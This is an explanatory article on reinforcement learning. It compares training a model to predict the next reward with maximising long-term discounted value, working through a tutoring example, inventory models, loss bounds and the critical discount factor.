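# Predicting the next reward versus maximising long-term value: when the one-step shortcut works and when it fails

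## What is the difference between predicting the next reward and maximising long-term value?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that act repeatedly and learn from the consequences. For example, a news site might pick a story for each visitor, or a tutoring program might decide whether to explain an exercise or let the student struggle. After each decision, the system records a reward, which is a number that measures how well the decision went, based on something like whether the visitor clicked or the student answered correctly. The system's owner usually wants a large total reward over months or years. A common shortcut is to train a model to predict the immediate reward of each available action, then take the action with the highest prediction. In some problems this leads to exactly the same decisions as planning for the long-term total, but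 in others it leads to much worse ones, even when every prediction is correct.

### States, values and the Bellman equation

The standard mathematical model here is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each time step, the decision-maker observes a state s (whatever it knows that is relevant to present and future rewards), takes an action a, receives a reward r, and arrives in a new state s'. The new state depends on the old state and the action, usually with some randomness. "Markov" means that, given the current state, earlier history does not improve the forecast. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

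Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the example of a machine with ten states of repair, from 10 (excellent) down to 1 (unable to function). Each use may push the machine into a worse state, and the action "repair" returns it to 10. If repairs cost money, the whole benefit of a repair comes from the states that follow it.

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

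G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret it as the probability that the process continues after each step. The effective horizon is then 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 means looking about ten steps ahead and γ = 0.99 about a hundred. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and a policy that maximises it is called myopic. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that discounting is largely a mathematical convenience, since it keeps the algebra simple when there is no last step. The value of γ is therefore partly the designer's choice, and changing it can change which action is best.

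Two functions let one compare decisions by their expected return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action, which is how much expected return one gains or loses by taking a once instead of following the policy from the start.

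An asterisk marks the values of the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return from every state. These values satisfy an equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s')]

Here r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward, and E[V*(s')] is the value of the next state, averaged over the states that the action may lead to. V*(s') is itself the largest Q* available in s', so the equation refers to itself one step later. Hardt and Recht build it backwards from a final step. At the end nothing follows, so an action's value is just its expected reward. One step earlier, its value is that step's reward plus the best one can do at the end, and so on back to the present. (Their comparison is with driving directions: if the best route from Seattle to Los Angeles passes through San Francisco, its tail is also the best route from San Francisco.)

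A one-step reward model estimates only r(s,a), the first term of Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')]. At the final step the second term is zero, so the immediate reward is the action's full value. At every earlier step the model leaves out the second term, which is the expected discounted value of the next state.

### Turning decisions into a regression

Supervised learning fits a function to examples that pair an input with the desired output. An engineer can recast a decision problem in this form.

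1. Collect the logs. For each past decision, note the state, the action that the logging policy (whoever or whatever was in charge) chose, and the reward that came right after.
2. Cut every history into separate rows of the form (state, action, reward).
3. Fit a regression to the rows, for instance by minimising the squared error. Given enough data and a flexible enough function, the prediction for (s,a) approaches the average reward that followed action a in state s.
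4. When a new decision comes up, compute the prediction for each available action and take the action with the highest one.

*Introduction to Contextual Bandits* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) describes how a news site can choose which article to show each user. The site records which article each user saw and whether they clicked, fits a logistic regression to predict clicks from the user and the article, and shows the article with the highest predicted chance of a click.

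Step 2 removes foresight. The order of events in a history shows which states tend to follow which actions, but shuffling the rows doesn't change the least-squares fit.

Agarwal and Kakade object to the recipe for a different reason. The regression is reliable only for the kinds of pairs that the old system produced, and the new policy will often choose others. In their extreme case, the old system showed everyone the same article, so the log holds no evidence about any other. A low test error on such data is a poor guide to the clicks the site will get after launch. Any attempt to learn from the rewards of chosen actions faces some version of this problem. In *Efficient Exploration for Optimizing Immediate Reward*, Schuurmans and Greenwald (1999) therefore call learning immediate rewards fundamentally harder than supervised learning, though easier than full reinforcement learning, which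 must also cope with changing states. An engineer can repair the coverage of the data by trying actions at random for a while, which improves the estimate of r(s,a) but does not supply the missing second term.

### The contextual bandit

The cut at step 2 does not change which action scores highest in a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which actions affect the immediate reward but not future states. (The "context" is the state.) Since the next state does not depend on the action, γE[V*(s')] is the same for every action available in s. Adding the same number to every score does not change which is highest, so the action with the best immediate reward also has the best long-run value.

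Gazi and colleagues draw both problems as causal diagrams. The difference they highlight is an arrow from the action to the next state, which the Markov decision process has and the bandit lacks. They treat the bandit as a decision process that lasts one step, for which Q is the expected reward. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) makes the reverse comparison, describing a Markov decision process as a sequence of contextual bandits in which earlier states and actions determine each new context. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, uses a stricter definition of the bandit, in which the next context depends on neither the action nor the previous context. The argument above needs only independence from the action.

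Confusingly, the same names also refer to families of algorithms, as Gazi and colleagues remark. Teams knowingly run contextual bandit algorithms on problems that are not contextual bandits. Agarwal and Kakade admit that their own examples break the assumption that past actions don't affect the current context. A news recommender, for instance, uses the visitor's reading habits as context, and past recommendations shaped those habits. They ignore the effect because it is "often relatively small over short and medium time-spans". That practitioner's judgement is reasonable for a single visit to a news site, but it doesn't justify ignoring the effect over a year.

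*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes a tooth-brushing project whose designers expected a message sent one day to affect how receptive a user was the next. They still chose a bandit algorithm, which they described as setting the discount factor to zero, to make it easier to learn from scarce data. The algorithm therefore ignores how a message changes the user's next state, even though that effect is still present.

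### A tutor who gives answers

The difference can be calculated in a toy example where a program tutors a student who is either a novice or skilled. When the student is a novice, the program can give the answer or a hint. Giving the answer earns a reward of 1, because the exercise is completed correctly, and the student stays a novice. Giving a hint earns 0, but the student becomes skilled with probability 0.5. Once the student is skilled, the program earns 2 at every step forever, whatever it does.

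A perfectly trained one-step model correctly predicts a reward of 1 for giving a novice the answer, 0 for giving a novice a hint, and 2 for any action with a skilled student. The program therefore always gives novices the answer, and the only skilled students it encounters are those who arrive already skilled.

The long-run values take a few lines of algebra. Always answering a novice yields 1 at every step:

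1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

By the same sum, a skilled student is worth 2/(1−γ). Let H be the value of always hinting to a novice. The first hint earns nothing, and the student is then equally likely to be a novice still, worth H, or skilled:

H = 0 + γ[0.5H + 0.5 · 2/(1−γ)]

Moving the H terms to one side gives H(1−0.5γ) = γ/(1−γ), and so

H = γ/((1−γ)(1−0.5γ))

Hinting beats answering when γ/(1−0.5γ) is greater than 1, that is, when γ exceeds 2/3.

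| Discount factor γ | Always answer | Always hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 |

At γ = 2/3 the effective horizon is three steps, and the same threshold turns up if one drops discounting and lets the lesson end after a fixed number of exercises. With one or two exercises left, giving the answer is best. With three left, the two actions tie at an expected total of 3. With four left, a hint now followed by the best play afterwards earns 4.5 on average, against 4 for an answer. So the best tutor for a lesson of fixed length hints early and gives answers near the end. (Gazi and colleagues note the general point: with a fixed end, the optimal policy usually changes with the time remaining.)

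More data would not help the one-step tutor, because its predictions of 1, 0 and 2 already have zero error. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a less artificial example with the same structure. A drone provides network coverage to a dense crowd of users while its battery runs low. Hovering over the crowd earns the most immediate reward, but the drone has to leave and recharge to continue the mission.

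### Three procedures called "one-step"

People use "one-step" for three procedures, only one of which is short-sighted, and this causes a lot of confusion. The tutor example, with γ = 0.9, shows how they differ.

*Predicting one reward* is the shortcut described so far. The program compares r(s,a) across actions and gives the answer, because r(s,a) is 1 for the answer and 0 for the hint.

*Looking one action ahead with a value function* means computing r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] for each action and choosing the action with the largest result. The search goes only one step deep, but V(s') already accounts for later rewards. Under the optimal policy, a novice is worth 16.4 and a skilled student 20. Answering scores 1 + 0.9 × 16.4 = 15.7, while hinting scores 0.9 × (0.5 × 16.4 + 0.5 × 20) = 16.4, so the program hints. This one-step search picks an optimal action in every state of any such problem if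 the value function is exactly V*, but an incorrect value function can lead to a suboptimal choice.

A small loss at each decision can add up to a large one. The advantage of answering is only about −0.64, but a tutor who answers at every step loses that amount each time. The discounted losses total 6.4, which is the whole gap between 16.4 and 10.

*Making one round of policy improvement* starts from an existing policy, usually the one that produced the logs. Hardt and Recht describe the full method, policy iteration, as an alternation: estimate the action values of the current policy, switch in each state to the action with the highest value, and repeat. One round means stopping after the first switch. Suppose the current tutor always answers. A novice is then worth 10 and a skilled student 20. Answering scores 10, while a single hint followed by a return to the old habit scores 0.9 × (0.5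 × 10 + 0.5 × 20) = 13.5. The improved policy hints. (To estimate the 13.5 from data, somebody must have given at least a few hints.)

A single round of improvement takes long-run consequences into account, but it may not reach the best policy, because it values them as if the old policy would make every later decision. If a novice instead needs two hints, and every hint succeeds, the first hint moves the student to a halfway state, where answers still earn 1 and leave the student in the same state. Under the tutor who always answers, novices and halfway students are both worth 10. Hinting to a halfway student scores 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the first round switches to hints for halfway students. Hinting to a novice scores only 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the old tutor would never give the second hint, so the first round keeps giving novices answers. In the second round, a halfway student is worth 18,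 so hinting to a novice scores 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 and the policy switches to hints for novices too.

Both far-sighted procedures can estimate their values with an ordinary regression, as long as it predicts a long-run target instead of the next reward.

### Memory of the past is not foresight

Real tutoring programs have to infer a student's skill from a record of past exercises. A natural way to do this is with a recurrent model, a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. Bista recommends such memory for problems in which the decision-maker observes only part of the true state. Gazi and colleagues point out that the state can always be defined as the entire history so far, which makes the Markov property hold automatically, although that state may be far too large to work with.

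All of this improves the s in r(s,a), but the model still predicts only the next reward. With two hundred past exercises in memory, the recurrent tutor infers with near certainty that the student is a novice. It then predicts a reward of almost exactly 1 for the answer and 0 for the hint, so it still makes the myopic choice of giving the answer, only with more confidence.

A recurrent model may even learn that students who received many hints in the past earn higher rewards today, which makes its forecast of today's reward more accurate. But those past hints are the same for every action under comparison, so the pattern gives no credit to a hint offered now. In the original example, where the state is visible, a simple table with one entry per state and action and no memory chooses correctly if its entries hold Q* instead of immediate rewards.

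The amount of history a model uses and how far into the future its target extends are separate design decisions, though product descriptions often blur them. A recommender that uses a person's complete viewing history to predict the next click, then shows the item with the highest prediction, still has a discount factor of zero (γ = 0).

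## When does the action with the best immediate reward also serve the long run, and what is lost when it does not?

A program with a discount factor of zero sometimes makes the best long-run decision anyway. Let g be the action with the highest immediate reward in state s, and let a be any other action. By the Bellman equation, g is optimal in s if r(s,g) + γE[V*(s')|g] is at least as large as r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')|a] for every a. Here E[V*(s')|a] is the expected value of the next state after action a. Rearranging gives

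r(s,g) − r(s,a) ≥ γ(E[V*(s')|a] − E[V*(s')|g])

The left side is how much more reward g earns immediately than a. The right side is how much more a earns later by leading to better states. Action g is optimal in s if and only if the condition holds for every alternative a.

In the tutor example, answering a novice has a lead of 1 over hinting in immediate reward, whatever γ is. At γ = 0.5, a novice has a value of 2 and a skilled student 4, so a hint leads to an average value of 3. The right side, which is the discounted future gain from hinting, is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. This is less than the lead, so answering is optimal. At γ = 0.9, a novice has a value of 16.36 and a skilled student 20, so a hint leads to an average of 18.18. The right side is then 0.9 × 1.82 = 1.64, which exceeds the lead, so the program should hint.

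Computing V* requires solving the whole long-run problem, but the test also works with the myopic policy's own values if every state is checked. If no action beats the myopic choice in any state under those values, a round of policy improvement changes nothing, so the myopic policy is optimal. When the tutor always answers and γ = 0.9, the novice state has a value of 10 and the skilled state 20. The right side is then 0.9 × (15 − 10) = 4.5, so the policy fails this check too.

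### When the condition holds

The simplest case is the contextual bandit, where actions have no effect on the next state. The right side is then zero, so any lead is enough. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) examines features of a Markov decision process (MDP) that limit the damage from planning over too short a horizon. One of these, the action variation, measures how far a problem is from a bandit. For any two actions in the same state, one can sum the absolute differences between their probabilities of leading to each next state. The action variation is the largest such sum in the problem. A value of 0 means that one can safely treat the problem as a contextual bandit, and the maximum is 2 (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024, *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*). The tutor example has an action variation of 1,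 because a hint moves half of the probability from "novice" to "skilled".

Actions can also change the next state a great deal without changing its value much. For example, a courier might choose between two deliveries that end at depots on opposite sides of town. If both depots offer equally good work, the courier should take the better-paid delivery. A slightly better depot should change that choice only when the two deliveries pay almost the same.

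In other problems, the action with the best immediate reward also has the best later effects. Fixing a leak, for example, saves water today and prevents rot next year. The right side is then negative, and the condition holds however large the delayed effect is. So evidence that actions have large long-term effects doesn't by itself show that a one-step model will choose badly. It chooses badly only if those effects favour a different action by more than the lead in immediate reward.

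When the condition holds, the reward model only has to rank the actions correctly within each state. A model that predicts 0.6 for an answer and 0.1 for a hint makes the same decision as one that predicts the true rewards of 1 and 0. But a very accurate model can still pick the wrong action if two actions earn nearly the same reward.

### Inventory and other static problems

Operations researchers looked for problems in which short-sighted decisions are exactly optimal, because they are much easier to solve. Veinott (1965), in *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem*, studied a firm that regularly reviews its stock of several products and decides how much to order. Demand can change over time, customers may wait for items that are out of stock, and the firm pays for goods, storage and shortages. Veinott gave conditions under which the firm should top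 up its stock to an easily calculated target level in each period.

A firm can ignore the future here even though today's order affects tomorrow's stock. Suppose a shop buys lamps for $10 each and has a weekly discount factor of 0.9. A lamp left over this week saves the shop from buying one next week, which is worth $9 today. Stocking a lamp that doesn't sell therefore costs only $1 plus storage. The shop can weigh this against the cost of running out, and it needs a demand forecast only for the current week.

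This reasoning works only if the shop would otherwise have bought the lamp next week. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* (1995) similarly describes a myopic firm as ordering as if it could recover the full purchase price of any leftover stock. Myopic ordering is optimal when demand is increasing. When demand is about to drop, as it is for garden chairs in September, leftover stock is worth less than its purchase price, so a firm that orders myopically can order too much.

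With several products, leftover stock of one can affect orders for the others. Ignall and Veinott (1969), in *Optimality of Myopic Inventory Policies for Several Substitute Products*, found that myopic ordering is optimal from any starting stock if, among other conditions, having more of one product never leads the policy to stock more of another.

The "immediate cost" in these models already includes a value for what remains at the end of the period. If the shop trained a model on weekly cash flow alone, an unsold lamp would look like a loss of $10 instead of $1, and the shop would stock too few lamps.

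Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave more general conditions under which a firm can replace the long-run problem with a static one:

- The reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action, r(s,a) = f(s) + h(a).
- The probabilities of the next state depend on the action but not on the current state.
- The solution of the static problem is available again at every later step.

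These conditions help because they make an action's full effect independent of the current state. If we credit each state's reward f(s') to the action that led there, that effect is h(a) + γE[f(s')|a]. The decision-maker can therefore find the best action once and repeat it forever.

For instance, suppose a hotel can clean its rooms thoroughly each night for 3 or lightly for 1. Thorough cleaning brings in 10 the next day and light cleaning brings in 6, regardless of how the rooms looked before. At γ = 0.9, thorough cleaning is worth −3 + 9 = 6 and light cleaning −1 + 5.4 = 4.4. The hotel needs to look one day ahead, but no further. A model that predicted only the current night's reward would choose light cleaning, because it costs less. The tutor example doesn't meet Sobel's second condition, since a skilled student stays skilled whatever the program does.

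These results are easy to get slightly wrong. Veinott published *A Correction for "Optimal Policy for a Multiproduct Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem"* after a reader noticed that two of the theorems were false as stated and needed a stronger assumption. Köchel (1985), in *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"*, showed by example that Sobel's assumptions were also too weak and proposed stronger ones. Specialists overlooked these assumptions even in small, fully specified models, so a team should be cautious about claiming that a live system meets the conditions exactly. Still, researchers have found more problems that myopic policies solve optimally. *On the Optimality of Myopic Policies in Sequential Decision Problems* (1975) added a case of portfolio selection, and *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* (2010)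 added models of revenue management and investment.

### Choosing a radio channel

In some problems an action also affects what the decision-maker will know later. Ouyang and Teneketzis (2013), in *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels*, consider a user with several identical radio channels whose quality changes randomly. At each step the user picks one channel, observes its quality and earns a reward that depends on it. The other channels keep changing unobserved, so the user has only a probability forecast for each. The channel with the best forecast has the highest expected immediate reward, but trying another might provide more useful information.

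This is an example of a restless bandit, a problem in which the options change even when nobody chooses them. The best policy for restless bandits in general is unknown. Ouyang and Teneketzis prove, however, that the user should always pick the channel with the best forecast if four assumptions hold:

- The better a channel is now, the better it is likely to be at the next step.
- The user can rank the channels at the start. One forecast ranks above another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every quality level. The starting forecasts must also be ones that the channels' random changes could produce.
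- Forecasts for unobserved channels stay within a limited range. A channel that the user has just seen in a good state therefore goes to the top of the ranking, and one just seen in a bad state goes to the bottom.
- The rewards for different quality levels are far enough apart that the immediate gain from using the best channel outweighs any later loss.

The resulting policy is to stay on a channel while it is good and move to the next one in the ranking when it turns bad. The user needs only the ranking, not exact reward predictions.

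The last assumption plays the same role as the reward lead in the general condition. In a worked example with six channels and five quality levels, Ouyang and Teneketzis set the rewards to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each step up in quality adds 1 to the reward, which outweighs the calculated future effects of about 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.78. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so the myopic policy may also be optimal in some systems that break them.

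### The performance difference lemma

When the myopic policy is not optimal, one can calculate its loss exactly with the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. Call them "new" and "old", and start both in state s₀:

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E_new[A_old(s₀,a₀) + γA_old(s₁,a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂,a₂) + …]

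A_old(s,a) is the advantage of action a under the old policy. The average E_new runs over the states and actions that occur under the new policy. (Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ. The version here has ordinary values, as in Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021).)

The proof is short:

1. Write V_new(s₀) as the expected sum of γᵗrₜ₊₁ over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …
2. To each term, add γᵗ(γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ)). Nearly everything in these additions cancels from one step to the next, and only −V_old(s₀) remains. The total is now V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀).
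3. The term for step t has become γᵗ(rₜ₊₁ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ)). Given the state and action at step t, the expression in brackets averages to Q_old(sₜ,aₜ) − V_old(sₜ), which is the advantage.

In the earlier tutor example with γ = 0.9, an advantage of −0.636 per answer added up to a loss of 6.36. That sum is an instance of the lemma, with the myopic policy as the new policy and the optimal policy as the old one.

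The lemma gives the same total with the roles reversed. Under the myopic policy, a single hint to a novice has an advantage of 13.5 − 10 = 3.5. A tutor who always hints still has a novice after t steps with probability 0.5ᵗ. The sum is 3.5 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 3.5/0.55 ≈ 6.36.

The reversed version shows why the loss is hard to estimate from logs. The log shows the states that the current policy visits, but the gain from switching to the optimal policy depends on the states that the optimal policy would visit. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. In the example of the student who needs two hints, a tutor who always answers sees only novices. A single hint has an advantage of −1 for them, so judging by the states in the log, no change of action would help. The benefit of hinting comes entirely from halfway students, for whom a hint has an advantage of 8, and this tutor never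 meets one.

### Bounds on the loss

The exact loss is often out of reach, but the lemma also gives a simple upper bound. Suppose that in every state, the expected values of the next state under any two actions differ by at most δ. The myopic action earns at least as much immediate reward as the optimal action, so it can lose at most γδ per decision. Adding up the discounted losses gives

loss ≤ γδ/(1−γ)

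For the tutor, δ is 18.18 − 16.36 = 1.82, so the bound on the loss is 16.4, while the actual loss is 6.36. The bound is useless here because it equals the whole value of a novice under the best policy. It is this loose because it leaves out the extra immediate reward of 1 that answering earns at every step, which is worth 10 in total. If the myopic action earns at least m more immediate reward than the optimal one wherever the two differ, and m is no more than γδ, the bound improves to (γδ − m)/(1−γ). With m = 1, this gives exactly 6.36.

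The simple bound is more useful when δ is small compared with the rewards. For example, if the reward is about 1 per step, γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.05, the total return is about 10 and the myopic policy loses at most 0.45.

So far the reward predictions have been perfect. Suppose instead that each can be wrong by up to ε. The model might overestimate the action it picks by ε and underestimate the best alternative by ε, so it can give up as much as 2ε of immediate reward per decision. The bound becomes

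loss ≤ (γδ + 2ε)/(1−γ)

Collecting more data can reduce ε but not δ. With ε = 0.1, the tutor's bound rises by 2, to 18.4. The actual loss stays at 6.36 because the true rewards, 1 and 0, are too far apart for errors of 0.1 to change the ranking.

The myopic policy can also be treated as a planner that assigns every state the same value. Kakade and Langford cite a standard guarantee that a planner with an imperfect value function loses at most 2γe/(1−γ) when no state's value is off by more than e. If the constant is halfway between the highest and lowest true values, e is half their range. The tutor's range is 20 − 16.36 = 3.64, so the bound is 32.7. This is weaker than 16.4 because it depends on the range of values across all states, while δ compares only the consequences of actions available in the same state.

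All of these bounds depend on V*, which a team with a one-step model rarely knows. Jiang and colleagues derived a bound, restated by Lefebvre and Durand, that avoids V* in the myopic case. Let D be half of the action variation, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Let K be the difference between the highest and lowest "best immediate reward" across states. Then

loss ≤ γDK / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−D)))

This comes from comparing the optimal and myopic policies from the same starting state. At each step they move to different states with probability at most D, so one can treat them as still together after t steps with probability at least (1−D)ᵗ. While they are together, the myopic policy earns at least as much as the optimal one. Once they separate, the optimal policy can earn at most K more per step. Summing γᵗK(1 − (1−D)ᵗ) over all steps gives the formula.

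The tutor has D = 0.5 and K = 2 − 1 = 1, so the bound is 8.2, half as large as the one based on δ. The remaining gap of 1.8 between the bound and the true loss is the immediate reward that a hinting tutor gives up while the student is still a novice. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the formula further by measuring the action variation only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree. (They also show that a short horizon can reduce the harm from errors in an estimated model, a benefit that these bounds don't count.)

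### Losing almost everything

There is no general limit on the fraction of the available reward that a short-sighted policy can lose. Wang (2026), in *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings*, models a start-up whose value goes up and down randomly. The founder receives a prize if the value reaches a target, but gets nothing if it first falls to a lower limit, where the company fails. The founder can switch between activities that differ in cost, average progress and risk.

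Wang's myopic founder always picks the activity that makes the most progress per dollar. Maximising immediate reward would instead mean choosing the cheapest activity, but the two rules have a similar flaw. When the company is close to failure, the founder should pay extra for a safer activity, because failure ends the process and forfeits the prize. Wang proves that the myopic founder's loss can come arbitrarily close to the entire prize.

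In a numerical example, the company fails if its value falls to 0 and earns a prize of 10 if its value reaches 10. The best policy uses the safest of three activities up to a value of about 2.2, a moderate one up to about 4.3, and the most cost-effective one after that. The myopic policy uses the most cost-effective activity throughout. Its largest loss relative to the best policy is 7.4, when the company is about 8% of the way from failure to success. Solving Wang's equations at that point gives an expected payoff of about 9.0 for the best policy and 1.6 for the myopic one.

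*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example. At every step, a program can take a reward of 4 or continue along a path that gives a reward of 1,000 after six steps. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward yielded 792 and always following the path yielded 33,000. The program had an exact model of its environment, so bad predictions did not cause the shortfall of almost 98%. When Lamont and colleagues varied the discount factor γ, the program took the small rewards at values up to 0.4 and followed the path at 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because its planning method was only approximate.

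### The critical discount factor

This kind of switch happens because the optimal policy depends on γ. Suppose someone makes a single choice between a reward of 1 now, 2 after one step and 5 after three steps. The present values are 1, 2γ and 5γ³. Taking 1 now is best for γ below 0.5, waiting one step is best between 0.5 and about 0.63, and waiting three steps is best for all higher γ.

The same is true of every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The discount factor above which the optimal choice no longer changes is called the critical discount factor, or Blackwell discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that it always exists and lies below 1. In the tutor example it is 2/3.

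The proof relies on two facts. First, a finite problem has only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and at least one of them is optimal for any given γ. Second, the value of each such policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the values of two policies are then either identical or equal at only finitely many points, so beyond some value of γ their ranking no longer changes. The range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. A myopic policy may be optimal only in the first interval, which starts at γ = 0 and may end well before the critical discount factor.

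When the discount factor is below the critical value, even a program that plans ahead can settle for a poor outcome. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) describes a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the program reaches a goal, except that steps in a puddle give −0.5. The critical discount factor there is about 0.7. Below it, the program stays in the puddle and ends with a total of −11, while the best route to the goal gives −6.5.

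The critical discount factor, above which the program does better to pursue the long-run reward, depends on how long that reward takes to reach. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a program that can stay where it is and earn a tiny reward x at every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. Walking is better when γᴴ is greater than x, where γ is the discount factor, so the critical value is the H-th root of x. For x = 0.01, it is 0.63 if the walk takes 10 steps, 0.955 if it takes 100 and 0.995 if it takes 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the program therefore stays put when the walk takes 1,000 steps, and earns 1% of the reward it could eventually have had at each step.

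In larger problems the critical value can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues report that the corresponding effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), can grow roughly as 2^(n/3) in the worst case, where n is the number of states, so it would double with every three states added. Planning takes longer as γ approaches 1, so setting γ very high just to be safe can add a lot of computing time.

A discount factor above the critical value doesn't guarantee good behaviour if the planning is approximate. In Denis's example with x = 0.01 and a walk of 100 steps, the program should walk at γ = 0.96. But at the start, walking is worth 0.42 and staying is worth 0.25, on a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 25. An error of less than 1% of that scale can make the program stay where it is.

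## How does limited data change the comparison?

In Denis's example, an error of less than 1% made a far-sighted program stay where it was. Errors of that size are normal when a program learns from data, and they tend to grow the further ahead it looks. A short-sighted learner can therefore beat a far-sighted one on the same data, even when the owner cares about the long run.

### Noise and compounding errors

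A return adds up many rewards, so it also adds up their noise. If the noise in each reward is independent and has variance σ², the noise in the return has variance

σ² + γ²σ² + γ⁴σ² + … = σ²/(1−γ²)

This is 5.3 times the variance of a single reward at γ = 0.9, and 50 times at γ = 0.99. The gap between the actions can also be smaller. In the tutor example at γ = 0.9, hinting leads by 0.64 in long-run value, while answering leads by 1 in immediate reward. The number of samples needed to tell two averages apart is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap, so ranking the two actions by return takes about 13 times as many samples as ranking them by immediate reward, even before counting the randomness in whether a hint works. The one-step learner therefore settles on a ranking much sooner, but in this example it wrongly ranks answering above hinting.

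A program can learn a model of how states change and simulate the future instead of waiting for full returns. But if each simulated step has a 2% chance of error, 82% of simulations are still error-free after 10 steps and only 13% after 100. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this by choosing a separate planning horizon for each state, based on how much model error builds up around it. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) found that as simulations grew from one step to nine on simulated control tasks, the bias in the estimated direction of improvement fell steadily in all tasks but one, while the sampling error rose.

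Learned value functions have a similar problem. A common method, temporal difference learning, trains the estimated value of a state towards r + γV(s'), where V(s') is the estimated value of the next state. An error in one state's value therefore spreads to the states before it. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a "combination lock", a row of states in which one action moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start. The paper compared the usual target with one that adds up 64 actual rewards before using an estimate. With 512 states, estimates then pass from the end of the row to the start in about 8 steps instead of about 512. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the version with the usual target had much larger errors against the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock got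 longer.

Park and colleagues also trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None solved all the tasks, even with networks up to 35 times larger. Using longer stretches of actual reward, which shortens the chain of estimates, helped on many tasks. But the program is still trained to maximise the long-run total, so the experiments are evidence that long-run learning is hard, but they don't show that a myopic policy would do better.

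### Why a shorter planning horizon can help

Suppose the tutor knows the rewards but must estimate p, the probability that a hint makes a novice skilled. Repeating the earlier algebra with p in place of 0.5 shows that hinting is better when p is greater than (1−γ)/γ. The owner's true discount factor is 0.9, and the tutor has tried five hints. The tutor can plan with γ = 0.9 or a lower value.

| Discount factor used for planning | Hints if the estimate of p exceeds | Chance of wrongly hinting when p is really 5% | Chance of wrongly answering when p is really 50% |
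|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | never hints | 0% | 100% |

When hints rarely work, one lucky success in five tries raises the estimate to 20%, and a program that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 starts hinting to every novice. That policy is worth 6.2 to a novice, compared with 10 for always answering. Planning with 0.7 almost eliminates this mistake, but the program then fails to hint half the time when hinting is worthwhile. With plenty of data, planning with 0.9 gives the right policy in both cases, while planning with 0.7 is still wrong whenever the chance p that a hint works is between 11% and 43%, however many hints the program has tried.

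Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, turned this idea into a general result. They study a program that estimates a model from data, treats the model as correct, and computes the best policy for it. Such a program can overfit by choosing a policy that suits chance patterns in the data. They argue that a lower discount factor reduces this risk because it leaves fewer policies to choose from.

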